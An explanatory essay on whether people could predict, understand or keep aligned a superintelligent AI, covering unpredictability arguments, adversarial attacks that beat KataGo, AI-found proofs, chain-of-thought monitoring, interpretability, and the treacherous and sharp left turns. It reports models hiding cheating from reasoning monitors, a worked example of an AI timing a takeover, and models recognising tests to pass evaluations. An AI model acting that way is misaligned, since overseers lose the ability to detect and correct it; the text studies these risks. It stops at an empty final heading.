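Yudkowsky thinks people can still know some things about a smarter agent. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, so they could predict the outcome of a game better than its individual moves. His 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* compares this to riding through an unfamiliar city while a friend drives to the airport. If the route has 20 junctions with three exits each, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns. The passenger has almost no chance of predicting the right one, but can still be confident of reaching the airport.

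Elo ratings put numbers on this kind of confidence. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half.

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |

Suppose a player with an 800-point rating advantage wins in 40 moves, and a spectator can guess each move correctly half the time. The spectator's chance of guessing all 40 is about one in a trillion. A spectator who guessed each move correctly 90% of the time would still get the whole sequence only 1.5% of the time. Yet either spectator could safely bet on the stronger player to win. A larger advantage makes the result more certain but usually makes the moves harder to guess.

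The unpredictability of a more intelligent agent differs from that of a random process. Suppose the chess program Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a spectator with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. Yudkowsky imagines a second program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random according to the spectator's probabilities. The spectator finds each program's next move equally hard to predict, but Deep Blue will probably win and RandomBlue will probably lose. A surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while a surprising move by Deep Blue probably means it found something the spectator missed.

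### How much depends on knowing the goal

Critics of Vinge's "opaque wall" can reasonably reply that an agent's results become more predictable as it becomes more capable, if people know what it is trying to achieve. But people may be much less sure of a superintelligence's goal than of a chess program's, which is fixed by the rules of the game.

Suppose developers are 90% sure they know a system's goal, and suppose the result they expect would hardly ever happen if they were wrong. If the system achieves its goals 76% of the time, they should give that result a probability of about 68%. If it achieves them 99% of the time, the probability rises to about 89%. Even if the system always achieved its goals, the probability would not exceed about 90%, because the developers might be wrong about the goal. In that case, a more capable system would be more likely to produce some other result.

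People could still predict some things about an agent whose goal they did not know. Yudkowsky imagines finding an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could infer that it moved energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for, because efficient energy use helps with many goals.

A forecast of the result also gives little information about side effects. A prediction that Garry Kasparov will win is consistent with a vast number of final positions, and in chess the differences between them don't matter. But a passenger being driven to the airport also cares whether the driver runs red lights.

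### Options that observers do not know exist

Yudkowsky (2015) made the stronger claim in *Cognitive uncontainability* that people may be unable to imagine all the strategies open to a smarter agent. A chess novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows it will not knock the board over. In the real world, however, nobody has a complete list of the possible actions.

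*Strong uncontainability*, a companion essay, gives the example of someone from the 10th century guessing how people in the 20th century would cool a house. They might suggest building it somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but not air conditioning. Even if they saw the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

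This is worse than being unsure which of several known options an agent will choose. A guard who doesn't know which of three doors a prisoner will try can lock all three, but that will not help if there is also a tunnel the guard has never heard of. The guard could allow a 10% chance for "something else" but would still not know where to look. If the tunnel were like the air conditioner, the guard could study a drawing of it and still not recognise it as an escape route.

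The main argument for expecting such surprises is historical. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated 20th-century technology, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know everything relevant. Some subjects, such as human psychology, are also complicated and poorly understood. But people know other subjects very well, and chemistry gives good reason to think that no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

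Knowing the basic laws does not reveal everything they allow, however. The Linux kernel's code is public, yet AI systems found security flaws in it that its developers had not known about, though the developers could understand each flaw once they saw it. This is good evidence that a more capable system would find options people had missed, but weaker evidence that it would find options people would not recognise even when they saw them.

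### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn Vinge's argument into a proof. He argued that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. He reasoned that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make those decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

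At most, this shows that no person could predict every decision. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists a later version of the paper whose title makes this explicit with the phrase "All Actions of a Smarter Agent". A person might still predict most actions, or the few that matter. The proof also doesn't show how much would remain unpredictable. If Anna is slightly better at chess than Ben, the same reasoning implies that Ben cannot predict all her moves, but he might still predict nine out of ten.

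It is also doubtful that predicting the system's decisions requires being as smart as the system. As with Deep Blue, someone could match its decisions by running a copy of it. Someone who needed a year to work out each decision could match them too, but would be far less capable in practice. The contradiction arises only if the person predicts without help and about as fast as the system decides.

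Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. As with the halting problem, many individual programs can still be analysed, and developers can choose to build programs that are easier to analyse. He also mentions Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes follow predictable rules at a larger scale even though nobody can predict their details without simulating every step.

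Yampolskiy accepts that people can make better-than-random statistical predictions about a superintelligence. He also quotes opponents of Vinge's view. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought its values would largely determine what it did with the matter it reached. Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would at least rule out some futures.

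Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make "100% safe AI" impossible. This conclusion assumes that people can make a system completely safe only if they can predict each of its actions. But a program that can only choose chess moves is harmless even if nobody can predict its moves. The assumption is more plausible for a system that can act freely in the world, because nobody can check all its options in advance.

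### Whether this would be new

People already cannot predict the individual outputs of today's systems. Yampolskiy cites Deep Blue and AlphaZero, whose developers did not know what the programs would do on each turn. A system also does not have to be smarter than people to surprise them. Yudkowsky points out that a less capable AI can be unpredictable if it searches among possibilities that people handle badly.

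Some of the unpredictability of language models is random, like RandomBlue's. A model usually picks each word by drawing from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. This randomness doesn't come from greater intelligence, and developers can remove it by having the model always choose the most likely word.

People already fail to predict single actions by current models and would still fail with a superintelligence, so this failure is a poor candidate for a difference in kind. Forecasting which new abilities a larger model will have is a separate problem, and it is already hard too. Developers currently rely on statistics from many outputs and on recognising harmful actions when they see them. Recognition would stop working if a superintelligence used strategies that people could not identify as harmful even after seeing them.

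### Weaknesses of superhuman Go programs

Yudkowsky's argument implies that people should at least be able to predict that a superhuman player will win, but experiments with Go programs have shown an important exception. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, through repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary also used KataGo's neural network to estimate how KataGo would reply to each move.

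The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers then added a rule that prevented these early passes, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the repaired program and got an adversary with a different trick. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The table gives the results against KataGo without the passing rule. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches ahead before each move.

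| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but they show that much more computation reduced the problem without removing it. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

Even amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. The Elo system treats a player's strength as a single number, so by its ratings such a weak player would have almost no chance against KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He could win even after giving the program the enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start.

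These results also qualify Vinge's argument. The adversary and the expert could not foresee all of KataGo's moves, but they could predict one decisive mistake well enough to beat it.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions containing these rings as the starting point for 0.08% of its practice games. The program soon learned to beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it found a slightly different version of the trick that beat KataGo again.

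*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more thorough repairs would last. The researchers attacked later versions of KataGo, which had practised on many more such positions. They also put another version through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against them. Finally, they trained a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's network design caused the weakness. The table includes Wang and colleagues' earlier result.

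| Repair | Program's search per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 visits | 47% |
| More practice, to December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| More practice, to May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Different network design | 65,536 visits | 78% |

All five of these adversaries used some form of the ring trick. The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, one newly trained adversary won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. An adversary that exploited this weakness won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

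In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer explained why the ring weakness persists. Rings can differ in size, connections and the stones inside them, so the number of possible situations is enormous. They are also rare when KataGo plays against itself, and what it learns from ordinary positions does not carry over to them well enough. Each adversary finds one or two of the situations that KataGo still handles badly.

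Training does little to close such gaps in KataGo's play. If a certain type of position arises once in a million games, losing every one of those games lowers its overall win rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points. But an opponent who can steer the game towards such a position may win nearly every time.

### What the Go results suggest about superintelligence

Like current AI, a superhuman system can therefore fail badly in situations that were rare in its training. KataGo had this flaw despite its strength, and attempts to repair it fixed only particular versions of it.

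A match in July 2026 showed how strong KataGo remains in normal play. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one. But Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts at about 17 points. It adds that KataGo had only 20 seconds a move, while Shin had five hours a game plus extra time. In the second game, he chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. This reduced the number of ways KataGo could surprise him, so he did not need to predict its moves.

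The same newspaper notes that when an AI ignores a threatened group of stones, human opponents assume it has a good answer. Yudkowsky would interpret a surprising move by Deep Blue the same way. This assumption is usually right, but it fails in the ring positions because KataGo has not detected the threat.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond Go. One sentence is enough to warn a novice about rings, but KataGo cannot use such a warning. A superintelligence with broad abilities probably could, and it might also look for its own weaknesses. Even so, such weaknesses can be very hard to find. Many professionals practiced with KataGo after it became public in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they trained a program to look for them.

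## Whether people could understand it

People might understand a superintelligence even if they could not predict it, just as a chess player who fails to predict a program's winning move can often see afterwards why it won. They might want to understand its results, the reasoning it writes down while producing them, or the computation inside it, and success with one does not guarantee success with the others. Mathematicians, for example, understand one another's theorems while knowing almost nothing about how their colleagues' brains produced them.

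### Checking an answer without finding it

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. A computer may need months to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but anyone given the factors can use a computer to multiply them and confirm the answer in a fraction of a second.

An AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found in July 2026, was just as easy to check. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of complex numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian is a determinant that measures how the map stretches space near each point. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains that, according to the conjecture, if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. ENIKOS's *AI και Μαθηματικά* (2026) reports that the counterexample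 was short enough to fit in a social media post. A sceptic can check it by calculating that the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, then confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means no map can undo it.

Some claims have no short check. One example can disprove a general rule, but proving the rule means ruling out every exception, and the argument may be too long to read. Outside mathematics, there may be no calculation that would settle the claim. If a superintelligence recommended a twenty-year economic plan, officials could check its arithmetic, but even after twenty years they would not know whether another plan would have worked better. The same problem limits any scheme in which weaker judges supervise stronger models.

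### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n stays very close to the number expected if each number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

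By the next day, the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed the proof. They and other mathematicians ran it through several checking programs. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that these checks also covered whether the code stated the real hypothesis and whether it exploited a loophole in the software.

Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but as Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge did not publish an explanation in ordinary language. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore 2026) puts the length of the written version at 60,000 pages. At 2,000 pages a year, a mathematician would need 30 years to check it. The longest proof by human mathematicians, the classification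 of finite simple groups, runs to well over 10,000 pages.

The proof may contain a shorter one, since Alpöge has said he expects most of the material will turn out to be unnecessary. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that would help elsewhere. Tao had said in March that the problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, reports that the proof seems to have needed no new type of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through chess moves, though he stresses that he is not a mathematician. If he is right, the obstacle to understanding the proof is mainly its amount of material, which fits Deutsch's view that people could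 understand anything a machine could, given enough time.

### Whether people can keep up

Time may be the main limit on what people can understand. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas in the Riemann proof for themselves, and AI keeps producing more results. In October, OpenAI released 372 results in one day, and Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs so far. If each result took a specialist a month to understand, that release would require 31 years of work.

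One of the results was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Some of the difficulty came from bad writing, with irrelevant citations and important claims scattered across the paper. She had OpenAI's Astra model collect the claims she needed. But the proof also used a recursive construction that she called "alien craziness". An AI system could rewrite a badly written paper in minutes, but specialists would still have to learn the construction.

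Mathematicians have already come to understand some AI proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by October, experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

An algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points in a network, went through a similar process before publication. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used AI to find a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, which researchers had sought for decades. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. So people can come to understand an idea they failed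 to find, at least when a few specialists have time to work on it.

### A proof of five pages

An AI proof of a famous problem can also be short. On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude on the invariant subspace problem. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem asks whether every continuous linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must likewise map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. The paper constructs a transformation that does not.

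Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) traces the idea to an OpenAI result from October on a weaker version of the problem. OpenAI's construction kept certain blocks of the space separate, while Claude linked copies of a block through small disturbances. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) notes that the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation within days.

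The five pages correspond to 3,753 lines of Lean. Computational Complexity (2026), a computer science blog, calls the ratio of a formal proof's length to the human version's length the "de Bruijn factor". Assuming 50 lines per page, the factor is about 15 for Claude's paper and about 6 for the Riemann proof. The Riemann proof is therefore long because its argument is long even in ordinary language, not because Lean is wordy.

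Lean removes the need to trust each step of a proof, but somebody still has to read the statement being proved. Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the Lean version matches the paper, and there are small differences between the two. Go Check Yourself examined the definitions and confirmed that they describe the original problem. It also removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the statement false, and Lean then rejected the proof. Reading a statement takes much less work than reading a proof, so people may be able to confirm results long after they stop following the arguments.

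The checking software could also have faults. Aaronson pointed out that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. He saw no sign of this in the Riemann proof. At the time, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, although several without one had failed. Mathematicians in both cases ran the proof through independent checkers, which makes such faults harder to exploit.

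The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight, so the Riemann code does not qualify. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". Mathematicians had already shown that hundreds of other statements follow from the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now rely on all of them. But they cannot apply an argument's methods to other problems if they do not understand the argument.

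### Teaching machine concepts to grandmasters

People may be able to learn a machine's ideas even if those ideas are new. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), using DeepMind's AlphaZero.

The researchers compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity that separated the two, and treated each as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero played more like the full version after training on examples of it, and if the concept fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

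Four leading grandmasters then tried to find AlphaZero's move in positions that illustrated the concepts. They studied its solutions, with no explanation in words, and attempted new positions of the same types. All four did better the second time, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Some of the moves broke ordinary chess principles, for example by giving up material for a long-term advantage.

The experiment was too small to show how large the effect is. Each player saw only about a dozen positions per stage, so a gain of 6 points means solving one more position. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also discarded any concept that the weaker program could not learn, which probably left the ones that people would find easiest. The results suggest that some superhuman chess knowledge can be taught to the best human players, but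 the study did not estimate how much cannot be.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps, usually in ordinary language, before they answer. Developers can read this text, called a chain of thought, and sometimes find a model planning to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, gives two reasons why the text can be informative. Models learned to reason from human text, so they tend to write out their reasoning as people would. And on hard problems they may have to write out their steps, because the network can do only so many steps in sequence for each word it produces.

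Suppose a network can do ten steps in sequence per word. On a problem with 40 such steps, it has to write intermediate results into its text at least three times. A later network that could do all 40 steps at once would not have to write any intermediate results. Its ability might have grown smoothly, but the developer would have lost the only readable record of how it solved the problem.

The reasoning that today's models write out is already an incomplete record of how they reach their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints in questions and looked at cases in which a model used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Models can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so these figures probably understate how much their written reasoning reveals on harder problems.

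Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the training had worked much better than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

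One accidental training run is limited evidence, but OpenAI researchers had found the same effect in a deliberate experiment. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in its reasoning.

Developers could also give up written reasoning because it is inefficient. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits. An internal state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, could hold up to 65,536 bits, nearly four thousand times as much. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues had a model pass such states back to itself instead of words. If this method came to work much better than writing, a company that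 kept its models' reasoning readable would have to accept weaker models.

An AI system's reasoning can be too long for people to read, even when they could understand each part. OpenAI's agents produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, Patel (2026) compared this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. People can inspect samples of such a record or ask another AI system to search it, but if they rely on another system, they have to trust its search.

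The readable reasoning of today's models is therefore weak evidence that people could read a superintelligent AI's reasoning. Readability depends on how developers currently build and train models, and they could lose it by changing a model's design, or by accident, well before superintelligence.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network from its internal activity. Developers can inspect every number in a network, but they can't understand how it works just by reading billions of numbers. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the first one's activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands or millions. Many features correspond to things people recognise, such as a famous bridge or an error in computer code.

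In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used related methods to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. When it wrote rhyming verse, it often picked a rhyme before starting the line. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

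The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Features also miss a lot. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Leo Gao and colleagues (2024) described GPT-4's activity using 16 million features. When they replaced the real activity with this description, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

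At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on narrower problems where it could measure progress. At the start of 2026, researchers could find particular concepts in a model and sometimes explain a particular answer, but they could not give a full account of a frontier model or rule out that they had missed something important in it.

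It is unclear whether models get harder to explain as they grow. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then tested how well each description predicted the neuron's activity. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored highly. Scores were worse for larger networks, but better when a stronger model wrote the descriptions. Progress in AI therefore makes networks harder to explain but also improves the models that explain them, and the experiment does not show which effect will be larger.

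The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has suggested that as AI models grow more capable, they may become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again, an idea Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019). Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and have confused ones instead. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like ours, but past that level they may become increasingly alien. If this is correct, success in explaining today's models could be misleading, because it would come just before the task got harder.

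### Whether machines would form different abstractions

AlphaZero provides evidence that capable networks share some concepts with people. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that its network had learned to represent many ideas that human players use, such as threats and king safety, although it had never seen a human game. These ideas seem to be useful in chess, so any strong player is likely to discover them. Schut and colleagues found that the same network also had concepts that did not appear in human games. A superintelligence might likewise have most of our concepts and many others.

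Language models start closer to us because they learn from human text. But Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether this is enough to give a machine good abstractions, since a machine, unlike a person, can handle every detail.

A machine that reasoned without abstractions would be harder for people to understand than one that used unfamiliar concepts. A chess grandmaster can learn a new concept from examples. But if a machine reached its conclusion by weighing millions of details, with no general idea behind them, there might be no shorter explanation to teach. The four-colour theorem may already be an example. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that worked through nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and nobody has since found a proof short enough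 to check entirely by hand.

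## Whether its goals and conduct would change

If people could neither predict a superintelligence nor follow its reasoning, their safety would depend on its goals. Today's models mostly behave decently, but that record would be a poor guide to how a superintelligence would act if conduct changed as ability grew, which could happen even if developers kept training models the same way.

### The treacherous turn

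In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined an AI that has different goals from its developers and understands its own position. As long as the developers could shut it down or retrain it, behaving well would serve its goals. Once it could win a conflict, that might no longer be true, and it might stop behaving well. Bostrom called this switch a "treacherous turn". The AI's goals would stay the same, and only its chances of achieving them would change.

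Suppose such an AI values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 45 and a failed attempt at 0. It does better to cooperate as long as its chance of success is below 45%. If that chance starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points with each new model, the first four models cooperate and the fifth attempts a takeover. The developers would see no decline in conduct beforehand. An AI that shared their goals would also have cooperated, so the record of the first four models would not help them tell the two apart.

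Developers can influence both p, an AI's chance of succeeding if it turned against them, and how high p must be before it would try. Better security lowers p, and an AI that gets more of what it wants by cooperating needs a higher p. An AI with no aims beyond its current task has no reason to wait for a better moment. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would very likely have goals of its own that differ from the ones its developers intended.

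The AI would also have to judge p correctly. If a company ran 1,000 copies and each had an independent 0.5% chance of acting too soon, the chance of at least one early attempt would be over 99%, which would warn the developers. But copies of one model tend to make the same judgments, so 1,000 copies may give developers far fewer than 1,000 independent chances to catch a mistake.

### The sharp left turn

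Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, described a second mechanism, which involves no patience or deceit, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that AI systems will at some point start working very well in domains far beyond their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees do not. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the systems' abilities will carry over to these domains but their alignment will not.

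He draws an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and this gave humans, among other traits, a liking for sex and sweet food, which at the time led to more surviving children. Human brains later proved able to work in very different conditions, but people used their new abilities to invent contraception and artificial sweeteners rather than to have as many children as possible. World fertility has fallen from about five children per woman in the 1960s to fewer than two and a half, although people are much richer.

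Yudkowsky, whose argument Soares was developing, attributed the difference to feedback. An AI with a false belief about steel will design bridges that fall down, so it has a reason to correct the belief whatever its goals are. An AI with the wrong goal gets no such feedback, because nothing has gone wrong by the standard of that goal.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program to reach a coin in a video game, where the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in its usual place.

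### Options that training never covered

An imperfect goal can also be harmless until an AI becomes able to act on it fully. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first, it can best do this by doing good work. Later, with the same goal and without having hidden anything, it finds that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more effective.

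More search alone can have this effect. Suppose one plan in a million scores very well on an AI's goal but does something its developers would hate, and the AI chooses such a plan whenever it finds one.

| Plans the AI considers | Chance that it finds a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

If the AI searched 100 plans per run, a developer could run a thousand tests and would probably see no harm. If the search grew steadily to 10 million plans and nothing else changed, nearly every run would cause harm. The example assumes that the AI gives no weight to what people would think of a plan. A more capable AI should also be better at recognising plans that people would hate, which would help if its goals gave it a reason to avoid them.

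### Whether evolution is a good model for training

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes the analogy between human evolution and AI training that is used to support the sharp left turn. He argues that animals learn a great deal during their lives, but this learning disappears when they die, and evolution only slightly shifts the mix of inherited traits. Humans became much more capable once they could pass on what they had learned. In Pope's view, AI training could not produce a leap in the same way, because every step already changes weights that the model keeps.

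The contrast is less complete than Pope suggests. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, so animals pass on some of what they learn. And a released model's weights are frozen, so it loses most of what it works out for one user. A good continual learning method might therefore bring AI a change somewhat like the one Pope describes in humans.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope draws too broad a conclusion when he explains one leap in human history and then rules out evolution altogether as evidence about AI development. The same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases.

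In any case, Pope's argument mainly concerns how fast ability grows, and people could have stopped pursuing descendants even if their abilities had taken ten times as long to develop. The analogy for goals is weak for a different reason, which is that nobody oversees evolution and steps in when something goes wrong. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, only two or three generations ago, so natural selection has had little time to respond. A developer who sees a model pursuing the wrong goal can start retraining it the same week. This advantage lasts as long as developers can detect the wrong goal and the model cannot stop them from changing it. Human evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce minds that pursue another, but it does not show how likely that is when developers are monitoring the process and can intervene.

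### Whether good conduct carries over too

Some researchers think that alignment generalises further than ability. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* reviews the debate between this view and its opposite. One reason to expect good conduct to carry over is that recognising a good result, like checking a proof, is usually easier than producing one. A language model trained on millions of human judgments may be able to predict what people would approve of long before it can do most of the things they want.

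The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. Judging work is easier than doing it, which helps if people keep checking an AI's work, but not if the AI works alone for long periods on matters nobody checks. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Knowing what people want is also different from acting on it, since a con artist needs to understand other people's wishes as well as a friend does.

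In their November 2026 conversation with Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much the good conduct of today's AIs, which Patel said seem "pretty nice", proves about superintelligence. They discussed whether superintelligence would be more like descendants or invaders. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Erdil is less worried about that period, largely because he thinks a rapid software explosion is unlikely.

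Byrnes's contrast between imitation and reward suggests that the better comparison depends on where an AI gets its goals. An AI that gets them mainly from human writing resembles a descendant, who may surpass their parents but still cares about many of the same things. One that gets them mainly from reinforcement learning on tasks is closer to an invader. Current models are a mixture of the two.

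Decent conduct is also stronger evidence when misbehaviour could help an AI system finish a task and the system has some reason to think it would get away with it. A chatbot helping someone with a recipe gains nothing by behaving badly. Several incidents in 2026 came closer to those conditions.

### Models that recognise tests

Developers would like to create such situations safely in tests, but models increasingly detect that they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell a test from ordinary use and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. Inconsistencies in a test's data or in its simulated tools' responses can reveal that it is a test.

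A model's conduct can appear to improve when the model has only become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If its successor behaves no better but recognises 98% of tests, they will measure 0.1% and may believe it is ten times safer.

Acting differently in a test does not by itself indicate a hidden plan. People drive more carefully when they see a police car, and few of them have a hidden plan. Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may conclude that nobody can get hurt.

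### The attack on Hugging Face

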